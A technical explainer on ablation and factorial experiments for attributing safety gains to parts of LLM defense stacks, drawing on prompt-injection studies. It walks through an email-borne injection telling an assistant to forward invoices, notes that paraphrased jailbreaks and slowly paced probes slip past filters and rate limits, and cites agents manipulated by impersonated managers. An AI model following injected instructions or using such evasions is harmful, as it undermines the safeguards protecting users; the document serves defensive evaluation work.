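# Designing ablations that attribute safety gains to the components of a defense stack

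## Defense stacks and the problem of crediting one part

Companies that build products on a large language model usually combine several safeguards against misuse. They train the model to decline harmful requests, put filters around it, give it written instructions and limit what it may do with other software. A defense stack is all the safeguards that act together on one AI system. The idea comes from computer security, where it is called defense in depth. Every safeguard misses some attacks, but another may catch them. This is also known as the Swiss cheese model, which *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) explains as layers with different weaknesses, arranged so that the holes do not line up.

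Developers change these stacks often, and after a change they measure the share of attacks that still succeed. If that share falls, they need to know which part was responsible, because every safeguard adds cost or delay and most also block some harmless requests. The usual method is an ablation study, in which they switch one part off, repeat the same attacks, and credit the part with the difference. This works well with one safeguard, but the result is easy to misread when several overlap.

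### One request through a stack

Suppose an employee asks an office assistant built on a language model to read a supplier's email and draft a reply. An attacker has planted a sentence in the email telling the assistant to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model has to read. Such attacks work because everything reaches the model as text. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) explains that a retrieved document appears alongside the user's instructions, and the model cannot reliably tell the two apart.

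The developer's software first attaches the system prompt, a fixed set of instructions that accompanies every request. Here it might include a line telling the model to read emails but never follow instructions in them. Nothing enforces that line, so it helps only as far as the model complies.

The next layer is the input filter, usually a classifier: a smaller model that scores how likely a text is to be an attack. The software blocks anything above a chosen score. Some designs clean the text first. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an input layer that removes stray characters, standardizes capitalization and corrects obvious typos. The employee's request is harmless and passes. A filter on the user's typing never receives the sentence planted in the email, because the assistant opens the email later. Microsoft's Foundry, a platform for building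 AI applications, offers checks at four points: the user's input, the call that an agent (a model able to act through other software) proposes to make to a tool, the content the tool returns, and the final output.

The model's input now contains the system prompt, the request and the email. Its training may lead it to ignore the planted sentence. If not, it proposes a tool call that would send the invoices to the attacker. A tool-call rule can be a few lines of ordinary code that, for example, allow attachments only to addresses inside the company. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, also describes a version in which the system pauses before a sensitive action until a person approves or rejects it.

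Last, an output filter checks the assistant's answer before the employee receives it. The filter does little against this attack, because the harm comes from the forwarded invoices and the drafted reply may look ordinary.

The attack fails if any one of these steps stops it, which makes a stack useful but also makes it hard to credit a single part. If a check on incoming emails had caught the planted sentence, the test would not have shown whether the tool-call rule works.

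In many stacks, the checks don't all receive the same traffic. In the typical layered design that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş describe, fixed rules handle the obvious cases, a second layer catches rephrased attacks, and a slower, more expensive model decides only the borderline inputs. By default, the system blocks anything still unresolved. How much the expensive model can contribute therefore depends on which inputs the earlier layers send it. A safeguard can also be enabled but idle. In OpenAI's toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer.

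### What a developer can change

A component is one part of the stack that a developer can change separately: a prompt, a threshold, a classifier, a rule, or a routing step that determines which inputs go where. A configuration is one setting of every component. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) count the system prompt among a system's configuration parameters, along with others such as the temperature (how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words) and the maximum length of an answer. To credit one component, an experimenter has to hold every other parameter fixed, including the ones that nobody thinks of as safety settings.

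Developers make three kinds of change to a defense stack, rewording prompts, moving thresholds and altering the architecture, and each behaves differently in an experiment. A prompt rewrite can't be applied by degrees, and it may shift the model's behavior on requests unrelated to its purpose. A threshold can be set at different levels, and moving it trades missed attacks against blocked harmless requests. In Microsoft's filters, for example, a control set to "low" flags content of low severity and above, while one set to "high" flags only the most severe content. A change to the architecture adds, removes or moves a component, or alters what reaches it, so it also changes the work left for the other components.

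Someone who means to change one part of a defense stack can easily change several. In Microsoft Foundry, a guardrail is a named set of controls, and a guardrail assigned to an agent fully overrides the one on the underlying model. If someone assigns a new guardrail to adjust the threshold for violent content but forgets to copy over the check for indirect attacks, the agent loses that check. Anyone comparing attack rates before and after would then mistakenly attribute the effect of losing the check to the new threshold.

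### Attack success and false positives

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Chouldechova and colleagues use the term "judge" for whatever determines whether an attempt succeeded. The judge may be a person, a simple search for certain words in the answer, or another language model, and it is often wrong. They also stress that a measured ASR is an estimate of the probability that attacks of a given kind would succeed under given conditions, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial is an estimate of survival among future patients. Comparing an ASR that allows ten tries per attack with one that allows a single try is the same mistake as comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, though it is much easier to make. An ablation therefore needs the same judge, goals and number of tries in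 every configuration. Whether it should also reuse the same attacks is harder to decide, because a real attacker may develop new ones against the configuration at hand (an adaptive attack).

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless requests that the stack blocks or refuses. An attack success rate (ASR) means little without it, since a system that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. McKenzie and colleagues allowed their test stack an FPR of 15%, which they describe as far higher than practical systems could tolerate.

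### Two safeguards, four configurations

In statistics, a factor is an input that the investigator deliberately varies, which here is a component of the defense stack. Its levels are the settings tested, such as "on" and "off". A run is one trial at one combination of levels, which here means one pass of the attack set against one configuration of the stack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) handbook chapter that contains *Cumulative residual standard deviation plot* has a glossary of such terms.

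Suppose a team tests every combination of two safeguards, an input filter and a paragraph of safety instructions in the system prompt. The figures are invented.

| ASR | Without safety instructions | With safety instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Without filter | 40% | 20% |
| With filter | 20% | 18% |

An effect in context is the change from switching one component on or off while every other component stays at a stated setting. Without the instructions, the filter lowers the ASR from 40% to 20%, a gain of 20 points. With the instructions, it lowers the ASR from 20% to 18%, a gain of 2 points. A team could correctly report either gain, depending on whether it added the filter first or last. The instructions have the same two effects because the table is symmetrical.

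The two safeguards' individual gains don't sum to their combined gain. Together, they reduce the ASR from 40% to 18%, a drop of 22 points. Their individual gains sum to 40 points when each is added first and 4 points when each is added last.

The discrepancy comes entirely from attacks that either safeguard would stop by itself. Suppose the team uses the same 100 attacks throughout, and each safeguard treats a given attack the same way whether or not the other is present. Forty attacks succeed against the bare system. Of these, 2 would be stopped only by the filter, 2 only by the instructions, 18 by either one, and 18 by neither. More testing would give a more precise estimate of how many attacks either safeguard would stop, but it could not determine which safeguard should get credit for them.

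The main effect of a component is its effect averaged equally over all tested settings of the other components. For the filter, that is the average of 20 and 2, or 11 points. The interaction is how much one component's effect changes with the setting of another, here 20 minus 2, or 18 points. In an example from the NIST handbook, the four responses are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Switching the first factor adds 2 at either level of the second, so the interaction is zero and the credit each factor gets doesn't depend on the order in which they are added. NIST's formula halves the difference between the two effects and would give an interaction of 9 points for the table above, so it is worth checking which convention a published figure uses.

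Some interaction is expected even between independent safeguards. If each stopped a random half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the ASR would fall from 40% to 20% and then to 10%, and the filter would be credited with 20 points if added first or 10 if added second. The 18% in the table suggests much heavier overlap than chance would produce.

### Four questions in one

"How much did the filter contribute?" can mean at least four things, and each has its own answer in this example.

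A team with no safeguards that is deciding what to buy needs to know the filter's effect on its own, which is 20 points. That figure doesn't help a team that already has the safety instructions, because the filter would add only 2 points for them.

A team thinking of removing the filter needs to know how much the ASR would rise without it. That increase is also 2 points, and if the filter's cost and false positives outweigh so small a benefit, the team can remove it. But removing only the instructions would raise the ASR by 2 points as well, and a team that removed both because each increase was small would return the ASR to 40%.

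The average, 11 points, is more useful when a team has to divide its effort among components and does not yet know which will stay. It gives equal weight to every tested configuration, including ones the team would never deploy. The Shapley value instead averages a component's contribution over every order in which the components could be added. With two components it is also 11 points, but with three or more the two averages can differ.

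The remaining question for a team deciding what to repair is whether improving the filter would help. Reliability engineers have long faced this question, and *Reliability Modeling, Analysis and Prediction of Wireless Mobile Communications* (2018) sets out two measures. The Birnbaum importance of a part is the probability that the system works when the part is perfect, minus the probability that it works when the part has failed. The improvement potential is the probability that the system works when the part is perfect, minus the probability that it works with the part as it is now.

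The stack works when an attack fails. With both safeguards on, it works against 82% of attacks. If the filter let everything through, it would work against 80%, and if the filter caught every attack, 100%. The filter's improvement potential, which is the gain from making it perfect, is therefore 18 points. Its Birnbaum importance, which is the difference between a perfect filter and a failed one, is 20 points. An ablation measures only the 2-point drop from removing the filter, so a component that contributes little in an ablation may still be the one most worth repairing.

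Improving the filter may also not help, because the 18 points are an upper limit that assumes every attack passes through the filter and the filter's verdict takes effect. In the case of the supplier's email, even a perfect classifier would have changed nothing if it checked only what the employee typed.

Nuclear engineers have worked with this variety of measures for decades. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined several for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, to evaluate the importance of a plant's containment and safety functions. In *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, Laitonen and Niemelä (2014), of Finland's nuclear safety authority, treat the choice of measure as depending on the decision problem, such as finding a system's vulnerabilities or targeting maintenance and inspections.

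### Where "ablation" comes from

The word "ablation" comes from the Latin for "carried away", and it reached AI from medicine. In the nineteenth century, the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' nervous systems and observed the effects. Neuroscientists still infer that a brain region is involved in a behavior if damage to the region produces a deficit in that behavior. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, applied the term to technical systems in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025), he did so because people do not always understand what each part of a system contributes, even when the system was deliberately engineered. Some later work stayed close to the surgical meaning. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) applied the neuroscientists'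 method to artificial networks, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists ways researchers now knock out a model's internal signals, such as replacing them with zeros or averages. Hütten and colleagues find that others in deep learning use the term more loosely, for tuning settings and replacing parts, often in experiments that justify a design choice after the fact.

Work on defense stacks also uses the word "ablation" loosely. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş distinguish four operations that are all called ablation: switching a component off, overwriting its verdict with a constant (substitution), correcting a fault in it, and replacing it with a stronger classifier. Switching a component off is by far the most familiar.

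## Removing or adding one component at a time

Most teams that try to attribute safety gains to the parts of a defense stack change one component at a time. In a removal design, they start with the full stack and switch off each component in turn, restoring it before they switch off the next. In a standalone design, they add each component by itself to the bare system. In a cumulative design, they start with the bare system and add components one by one, leaving each on, until the stack is complete.

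| Design | Configurations for components A, B and C | What the figure for B means |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | ABC, BC, AC, AB | What the full stack would lose without B |
| Standalone | none, A, B, C | What B would do for an unprotected system |
| Cumulative | none, A, AB, ABC | What B added to a system that already had A |

For k components, removing one at a time from the full stack takes k + 1 configurations, as does testing each one alone against the bare system. Teams that use removal usually also test the bare system, and teams that use standalone tests also test the full stack, which makes k + 2. Ten components then need 12 configurations, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

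Each of these figures measures a component's effect given which other components are present. In a cumulative study, the figure for the first component is its standalone effect, and the figure for the last is its removal effect. The figures in between are measured with some, but not all, of the other components present. Cumulative figures always sum to the total improvement, so they are easy to mistake for a fair division of the credit.

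### What developers of defenses report

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş classified how the developers of 19 layered defenses against prompt injection measured each component's contribution. Sixteen removed or isolated components, and the other three did not measure individual contributions. According to their table, nine of the sixteen tested components alone, often alongside the full combination, three added them cumulatively or in nested configurations, three removed them, and one tested every subset. Removing a component from a working stack, which is what "ablation" suggests to most people, was therefore less common than testing components alone.

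The two researchers found twelve of the defenses through keyword searches in November 2026 and added seven through a documented search with fixed queries and inclusion criteria. They used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to help with the coding and checked the results themselves. One of the 19 defenses is their own earlier system. They describe the set as a sample rather than a systematic review, so 16 of 19 is good evidence that the practice is common but a weak estimate of its rate in the field.

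Only one of the 19 teams fully states where a component's inputs go once the component is off. This detail can greatly affect an ablation's result. In a gateway that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş built, switching off one stage changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on how "off" was defined.

### A cumulative study and its order

In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025) tested assistants that answer questions from retrieved documents, and hid the attacks in those documents. They wrote 200 attack templates, expanded them to 847 cases and ran them on seven models from the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation.

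The stack has three components. A content filter compares each retrieved passage with known attacks and known harmless text. Guardrails in the prompt mark where each document begins and ends, and warn the model that documents may contain hostile instructions. Response verification checks the finished answer, partly with a small classifier trained to recognize the output of a successful attack.

The attack success rate was 73.2% with no defenses, 41.0% with the filter, 23.4% with the filter and guardrails, and 8.7% with all three after adding response verification. The drops are 32.2, 17.6 and 14.7 points, but comparing them favors the filter, which was added first and had the most attacks left to stop. As a share of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the filter stopped 44%, the guardrails 43% and response verification 63%.

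Assuming each component would stop that same share wherever it stood in the order, we can recalculate Ramakrishnan and Balaji's numbers for the reverse order. They did not test this assumption, and it would be false if the components overlapped.

| Component | Points credited, order tested | Points credited, reverse order (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 32.2 | 6.8 |
| Guardrails | 17.6 | 11.7 |
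| Response verification | 14.7 | 46.0 |
| Total | 64.5 | 64.5 |

The ranking of the three components is now reversed, although their strengths and the total are unchanged. Three components can be ordered in six ways, and the study ran only one. The Shapley value averages each component's contribution over all six orders, but computing it requires configurations that the study left out.

The ranking also depends on the mix of attacks. For attacks meant to persist across several rounds of retrieval, the drops were 17.5, 16.5 and 20.2 points, so response verification produced the largest drop even though it came last in the sequence.

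Two of the figures are also useful outside this order. The filter on its own lowers the ASR by 32.2 points, and removing response verification from the full stack would raise it by 14.7. But the guardrails' 17.6 points apply only to a system with the filter and without response verification. Ramakrishnan and Balaji conclude that no single mechanism gives acceptable protection independently. That may well be true, but the filter is the only component that appears alone in the four configurations they list.

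Their false positive rates are another reason for caution. The rate was 8.2% with the filter alone, 6.4% with the guardrails added, and 5.7% with the full stack. A component that can only block more requests could not have lowered the rate. They explain that response verification lets the system recover from overly aggressive filtering, so the filter's effect in the full stack is not quite the same as its effect alone.

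### Removing instructions from a prompt

In *SafeRedirect*, Pan, Wu and Yao (2026) applied the removal design to the individual instructions in a system prompt. The prompt addresses cases where a model writes harmful text to complete a legitimate programming task. For example, a program that tests a classifier for toxic text may not run until someone fills in the toxic examples. The model often writes them, although nobody has explicitly asked for anything harmful.

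The SafeRedirect prompt first describes the situations in which it applies, then gives three instructions: make the task fail on purpose, output the word "Refused." and leave every placeholder as it is. Across seven models, the prompt cut the share of unsafe responses from 71.2% to 8.0%. On three of those models, Pan and colleagues then removed one instruction at a time. They also tested a variant that kept all three instructions but replaced the detailed description of when they apply with a generic one. Each figure below is the percentage of unsafe responses in 300 attempts.

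| Prompt | Grok 4.1 Fast | MiniMax M2.7 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 90.7 | 69.3 | 82.3 |
| Full prompt | 4.0 | 26.7 | 3.0 |
| Without permission to fail | 49.3 | 40.3 | 19.3 |
| Without the fixed refusal | 81.7 | 40.3 | 2.7 |
| Without the placeholder rule | 3.0 | 50.3 | 23.3 |
| With a generic description | 90.3 | 50.0 | 15.3 |

Permission to fail and the detailed description mattered on all three models, but the effects of the other two instructions varied. On Grok, the safety gain depended almost entirely on the fixed refusal, and the placeholder rule had no measurable effect. On Kimi, the reverse was true. A developer who tuned this prompt on Kimi could reasonably delete the fixed refusal, then switch to Grok and find about four in five responses unsafe. Ablation results depend on the model as well as the stack, so a model upgrade is a reason to repeat the ablation.

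Even on one model, the size of an effect varied with the task. Removing the permission to fail raised Grok's unsafe rate by 73 points on one of the three tasks and by 21 on another.

The losses from removing components one at a time may not add up to the total gain. On Grok, removing each of the three instructions separately reduced the gain by 45.3, 77.7 and −1.0 points, or 122 in total, although the whole prompt's gain was only 86.7. The sum can exceed the total gain when components depend on each other, because removing either one destroys a benefit that needs both, so the sum counts that benefit twice. On Kimi, the three losses added up to only 36.3 points out of a gain of 79.3. The remaining instructions seem to have provided some of the missing one's benefit, much as happened with the filter and the safety instructions in the earlier invented example.

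Pan and colleagues suggest that some models respond mainly to directions about what to output and others to prohibitions on content. This explanation fits the table, but it is a guess. They did not test any instruction alone, so they cannot tell whether the placeholder rule would have been enough on Kimi.

### Matching threats to defenses

Some developers would like a simpler result, a list of which defense stops which kind of threat. Maiorano (2026) tried to produce one in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* for five categories from OWASP's community-maintained ranking of the main security risks in applications built on language models.

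Maiorano built four mock servers. The first had no defenses. The second had only a refusal filter, which looked for eight patterns typical of known attacks. The third had only budget controls, which limited the length of answers, the choice of model and the number of requests per second. The fourth had both the filter and the budget controls, plus authentication for the list of tools and a scrubber that removed passwords and personal data. An automated scanner then attacked each server with 17 probes, and Maiorano counted the vulnerabilities it found.

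| Threat | No defenses | Refusal filter only | Budget controls only | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency (tools open to anyone) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaks of the system prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Much of this is expected, but budget controls surprisingly eliminated the jailbreaks even though they don't read the prompt. The scanner sent all its probes from one address so quickly that the rate limit took effect after five requests in a second, and the later probes received only an error message. When Maiorano sent a different set of attacks slowly enough to stay under the limit, the budget controls blocked none of them, and they would not have blocked an attacker who did the same.

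The standalone tests also don't show what removing a component from the full stack would do. Maiorano credits the refusal filter with closing the jailbreak category, which it did when tested alone. But at the scanner's speed, the rate limit closed that category too, so removing the filter from the full stack would probably have changed nothing. Maiorano acknowledges that the design cannot measure interactions and says that would require testing the combinations.

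A second experiment tested whether the credit given to the refusal filter depended on how the attacks were worded. Maiorano had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash paraphrase each of 60 attack templates five times without changing its intent. The filter blocked 20% of the original jailbreaks (4 of 20) but only 5% of the paraphrases. For attempts to leak the system prompt, it blocked 25% of the originals (2 of 8) and none of the paraphrases. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the counts are small and five paraphrases of one template are not independent attacks.

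The comparison between the two sets of original attacks may be more damaging. The filter eliminated every jailbreak finding among the 17 probes, but the claim that it "closes jailbreaks" rested on only six of them. In the larger set, it stopped only a fifth of the jailbreaks, even before any paraphrasing.

Maiorano also put the full set of filters in front of a real Gemini model, got the same blocking rates, and concluded that the model's safety training added nothing measurable in this setup. The test is weak because it counted a block only if the reply contained a set refusal phrase or an error code, so it could have missed a refusal in Gemini's own words. Maiorano also did not run the obvious comparison, Gemini without the filters.

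### The argument over one factor at a time

Experimenters in other fields have argued about this method for a century. In his MIT lecture *Experimentation and Robust Design of Engineering Systems*, Frey (2008) quotes the agricultural scientist E. J. Russell, who wrote in 1926 that experimenters should ask nature only one question at a time. That year, the statistician R. A. Fisher argued in print for varying several factors together, and most statisticians have sided with Fisher since.

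*One-Factor-at-a-Time Versus Designed Experiments* (Czitrom, 1999) sets out the standard objections to varying one factor at a time. Designs that vary several factors together need fewer resources, estimate each effect more precisely, cover more of the possible settings and can measure interactions. In one example, an engineer planned three runs to compare a standard manufacturing process with a new one that used a different temperature and pressure. None of the runs tested the new pressure at the standard temperature.

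A cumulative test of two safeguards has the same gap. In the earlier example, a team that tested the bare system, the filter alone and both safeguards would measure ASRs of 40%, 20% and 18%, but would not know the ASR with the safety instructions alone. If it were 38%, the instructions would lower the ASR by 2 points with or without the filter. If it were 20%, as in the example, the instructions could almost replace the filter. The team's three measurements would be the same in both cases.

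Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer, in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, list another objection: the fixed sequence practically rules out random ordering, so gradual changes over time can bias the results. Suppose a team tests one configuration a day against a model hosted by another company, and the company updates the model on Wednesday. The team will attribute the update's effect to whichever component they changed that day.

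The method has had serious defenders. Frey quotes the statistician Cuthbert Daniel, who observed in 1973 that scientists who work in single steps "see and react to data more rapidly". Daniel added that if they really have learned a good deal this way, the effects must have been at least three or four times the average random error of a trial. Foster (2009), in *Combining Adaptive and Designed Statistical Experimentation*, adds that the method is easy to explain and needs little statistical training, but requires quick runs and large effects.

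Frey and his coauthors tested a version of one-at-a-time experimentation in which the experimenter keeps each change that helps before trying the next. They simulated it on 66 measurements from 27 published engineering experiments and compared it with a standard plan that tests a balanced subset of the combinations. The step-by-step version tended to find better settings when random error was less than a quarter of the size of the factor effects, or when interactions made up more than a quarter of the factor effects. With strong interactions and no random error, it achieved 86% of the possible improvement, compared with 67% for the balanced plan. With mild interactions and error as large as the effects, the balanced plan achieved 75% and the step-by-step version 69%.

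The method is good at finding a good configuration when interactions are strong, even though it cannot measure them. Frey and colleagues say that it yields less information to explain the improvement. Their result therefore supports using the method to improve a stack step by step, but offers little support for using it to determine which component produced the improvement.

### When one at a time is enough

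A removal test is enough to decide whether to drop one component, and a standalone test is enough to choose the first safeguard. Interactions between components don't undermine either decision, because each test includes the configuration the team would deploy. Each further change needs a new test.

The effect also has to be large for a team to trust a single comparison. One pass of 400 independent attacks at an ASR of 20% has a standard error of about 2 points, so by Daniel's rule a component should move the ASR by at least 6 to 8 points. Many components in a mature stack will have smaller effects.

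If removing a component changes nothing, the component may be redundant, or the attacks may never have reached it. Testing the component alone can help distinguish these cases, though if it depends on another component to send it traffic, the evaluator may need to check the logs instead.

A team that wants to know whether the order matters can run the removal and standalone designs together, which takes 2k + 2 configurations. That covers all eight combinations of three components, but only 14 of the 64 combinations of six. If a component's two figures roughly agree, its credit probably depends little on the order, although with three or more components opposite interactions can cancel out. If the figures are as far apart as the filter's 20 and 2 points, the team will have to test some of the combinations in between.

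## Testing every combination of components

A full factorial design tests every combination of the components' settings. If each component is either on or off, k components have 2^k combinations, so three components have eight. Removal, standalone and cumulative studies all measure differences between pairs of these configurations, so a team that has run them all can later calculate how much credit each component gets for any order of adding them.

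R. A. Fisher, the critic of changing one factor at a time, developed this design for agricultural research at Rothamsted Experimental Station in England and described it in a 1935 book on experimental design. Suppose a quarter of the plots in a field get no fertilizer, a quarter get nitrogen, a quarter get phosphate and a quarter get both. Half the plots then have nitrogen and half do not, and the same is true of phosphate, so every plot helps measure the effects of both. Frank Yates, Fisher's colleague, worked out a quick way to calculate these effects by hand.

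Testing every combination offers the same saving for defense stacks. Suppose a team runs 100 attacks against each of the four configurations of an input filter and safety instructions. Comparing the filter on with the filter off uses all 400 results, 200 on each side, and so does the comparison for the instructions. To match that precision by testing each safeguard alone, the team would need 600 attacks: 200 on the bare system, 200 with the filter and 200 with the instructions. It would still not have tested the two together. The saving applies only to a safeguard's effect averaged over the other safeguard's settings. The filter's effect at one setting of the instructions still rests on 100 attacks on each side.

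### Plus and minus signs

Statisticians write +1 for a component that is on and −1 for one that is off. The table below uses this coding for the invented example of the filter and the safety instructions. Each entry in the interaction column is the product of the entries in the two columns before it.

| Configuration | Filter | Instructions | Interaction | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | − | − | + | 40% |
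| Filter only | + | − | − | 20% |
| Instructions only | − | + | − | 20% |
| Both | + | + | + | 18% |

To calculate an effect, add the results marked plus in its column, subtract those marked minus, and divide by half the number of configurations:

Main effect of the filter = (20 + 18 − 40 − 20) / 2 = −11 points

Interaction = (40 + 18 − 20 − 20) / 2 = +9 points

A negative main effect means that fewer attacks succeed. For any two components A and B, the same formulas in terms of effects in context are:

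Main effect of A = ½ × [(effect of A with B off) + (effect of A with B on)]

Interaction of A and B = ½ × [(effect of A with B on) − (effect of A with B off)]

The filter's effect is −20 points in one context and −2 in the other, which again gives an average effect of −11 and an interaction (half the difference) of +9. The interaction is positive because the two safeguards together achieve less than the sum of what each achieves alone. Because of the halving, every effect is the difference between the average of one half of the results and the average of the other half, so all the effects have the same standard error if every configuration faces the same number of attacks.

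Three components give eight rows, and the formulas use A's effects averaged over both settings of the third component. The three-way interaction is half the change in a two-way interaction when the third component is switched on. Yates's method computes all the effects and interactions together. The experimenter lists the results in a standard order, takes the sums and differences of neighboring pairs, and repeats this on each new column, for a total of one pass per component.

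### Two scanners, alone and together

Testing a two-component stack with neither component, each one alone, and both together is a full factorial design. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of open-source scanners that Meta uses to protect AI agents. PromptGuard 2 is a classifier that looks for jailbreaks and injected instructions. AlignmentCheck reads the agent's written reasoning for signs that someone has diverted it from the user's goal. A third scanner, CodeShield, looks for security flaws in code the agent writes.

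Meta tested PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks against agents that use tools. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026), a guide for developers, gives the attack success rates with neither scanner, each alone, and both together. It attributes the lowest rate to all three LlamaFirewall scanners, but Meta measured that rate with only these two.

| ASR | Without AlignmentCheck | With AlignmentCheck |
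|---|---|---|
| Without PromptGuard 2 | 17.6% | 2.9% |
| With PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 1.75% |

PromptGuard 2 lowers the ASR by 10.1 points on its own but by only about 1.2 points when AlignmentCheck is already running. PromptGuard 2's main effect is −5.6 points, AlignmentCheck's is −10.2 points, and the interaction between the two components is +4.5 points.

Most of that interaction arises because AlignmentCheck leaves so few attacks for PromptGuard 2 to stop, not because the two overlap heavily. Alone, PromptGuard 2 stops 57% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and AlignmentCheck stops 84%. If each stopped the same share whether or not the other was present, the ASR with both would be 1.2%. The measured ASR is 1.75%, so the two overlap slightly more than they would by chance, but a gap of about half a percentage point could easily be noise.

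The size of an interaction therefore depends on the scale. If two safeguards each halve the ASR whether or not the other is present, they interact when effects are measured in percentage points but not when they are measured as proportions. A team should choose the scale that matches its decision. Percentage points are the right unit if it cares how many attacks get through, and on that scale PromptGuard 2 adds little to a system that has AlignmentCheck. Proportions are more informative if it wants to know whether two safeguards catch the same attacks.

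No change of scale can remove an interaction in which a component lowers the ASR in one context and raises it in another.

### Guardrails and an advisor in a control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports effects in both directions from an experiment on a simulated nuclear power plant. A team of AI agents, all running on the same language model, operates the plant. An attacker sends them messages for up to ten turns, for example posing as a manager or a supplier, and receives a summary of the consequences after each turn. The attack succeeds if the plant loses any of six critical safety functions, such as the removal of heat from the core. The simulator determines this from the state of the plant, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's reading of the text.

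The experiment has three factors with two levels each. The scenario is either normal operation or an accident that begins with a small coolant leak. A stack of ten guardrails is either entirely on or entirely off. It includes a two-person check on major actions, a signature check on incoming messages and a limit on how fast anyone can send them. The team either has or lacks a safety advisor, an agent that reviews the others' decisions and can advise but not veto.

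Lee and colleagues tested all eight combinations on two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran 72 attack sessions for each combination on each model, apart from a few simulator errors. The figures are attack success rates in percent, and the changes are in percentage points.

| Scenario and advisor | GPT, guardrails off | GPT, guardrails on | Change | Claude, guardrails off | Claude, guardrails on | Change |
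|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, no advisor | 26.4 | 20.8 | −5.6 | 38.2 | 33.3 | −4.9 |
| Normal, advisor | 18.1 | 1.4 | −16.7 | 33.3 | 43.1 | +9.8 |
| Accident, no advisor | 23.6 | 29.2 | +5.6 | 40.8 | 44.4 | +3.6 |
| Accident, advisor | 40.3 | 29.2 | −11.1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| Average | 27.1 | 20.2 | −6.9 | 36.4 | 38.5 | +2.1 |

With GPT-5.4 mini, the guardrails' main effect is −6.9 points, but that is an average of −13.9 with the advisor and zero without. A developer who tested the guardrails only on a team with no advisor would have concluded that they did nothing. (The text of the study places the 11.1-point drop in the accident scenario on the team without an advisor, but its table shows the drop on the team with one.)

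The formulas above give seven effects for each model:

| Effect on ASR, in points | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | −6.9 | +2.1 |
| Advisor | −2.8 | −3.4 |
| Accident instead of normal operation | +13.9 | +1.0 |
| Guardrails × advisor | −6.9 | +2.8 |
| Guardrails × scenario | +4.2 | −0.3 |
| Advisor × scenario | +11.1 | −5.9 |
| Guardrails × advisor × scenario | −1.4 | −4.6 |

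If the sessions were independent, the standard error of each effect would be about 3.5 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 4 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The guardrails' 6.9 points would then be two standard errors from zero, which is borderline evidence that they help.

The 72 sessions in each cell are not independent, however, because they consist of 36 groups of attack strategies with two trials each. If both trials in a group always ended the same way, 72 sessions would carry no more information than 36, and the standard error for GPT-5.4 mini would be about 5 points. Lee and colleagues also used a single random seed throughout, so we can't tell from their data how much the results vary between seeds. They recommend retesting the largest differences with more seeds.

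One interaction stands out more clearly than the guardrails' main effect. With GPT-5.4 mini, the advisor lowered the ASR by 13.9 points in normal operation but raised it by 8.3 points in the accident. Its main effect of −2.8 points is the average of these two and matches neither. Lee and colleagues do not discuss this reversal. It is the largest of four interactions, so chance may explain some of its size, but it would be the first result to check before putting such an advisor in a control room.

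Lee and colleagues instead emphasize the difference between the models and conclude that the same guardrails can lower attack success for one model and raise it for another. The evidence for a rise is weak, since the average increase of 2.1 points is only half its standard error. Even the 9.1-point gap between the two models' main effects has a standard error of about 5. The difference is largest in normal operation with the advisor present, where the guardrails coincided with a drop of 16.7 points for GPT-5.4 mini and a rise of 9.8 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but they caution that this result comes from a single cell.

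The proposed explanations are plausible. Most guardrails act on structured output such as action requests and citations of procedures, and Claude Haiku 4.5 may have put more of its harmful decisions into ordinary prose, which the guardrails cannot classify. In the logs, when attackers posed as authorities, the advisor running on Claude Haiku 4.5 also approved many requests that the GPT-5.4 mini advisor opposed. The advisor is a language model, so changing the model changed both a safeguard and the system it was protecting.

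Lee and colleagues go further, claiming that whether the guardrails raise or lower the ASR depends on the model and not on the configuration, but their table doesn't support this. Without the advisor, the guardrails lowered the ASR for GPT-5.4 mini by 5.6 points in one scenario and raised it by 5.6 points in the other, and both changes are within the noise.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of any single guardrail, because all ten switch on and off together. One of them is a veto channel for the advisor, which has no use on a team without an advisor, so some of the interaction between guardrails and advisor may be built into the design. A rule-based check on actions and a simulated approval console stay on even when the guardrails are off, so the measured effect is what the guardrails add to those two.

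### Three layers on a building-regulations assistant

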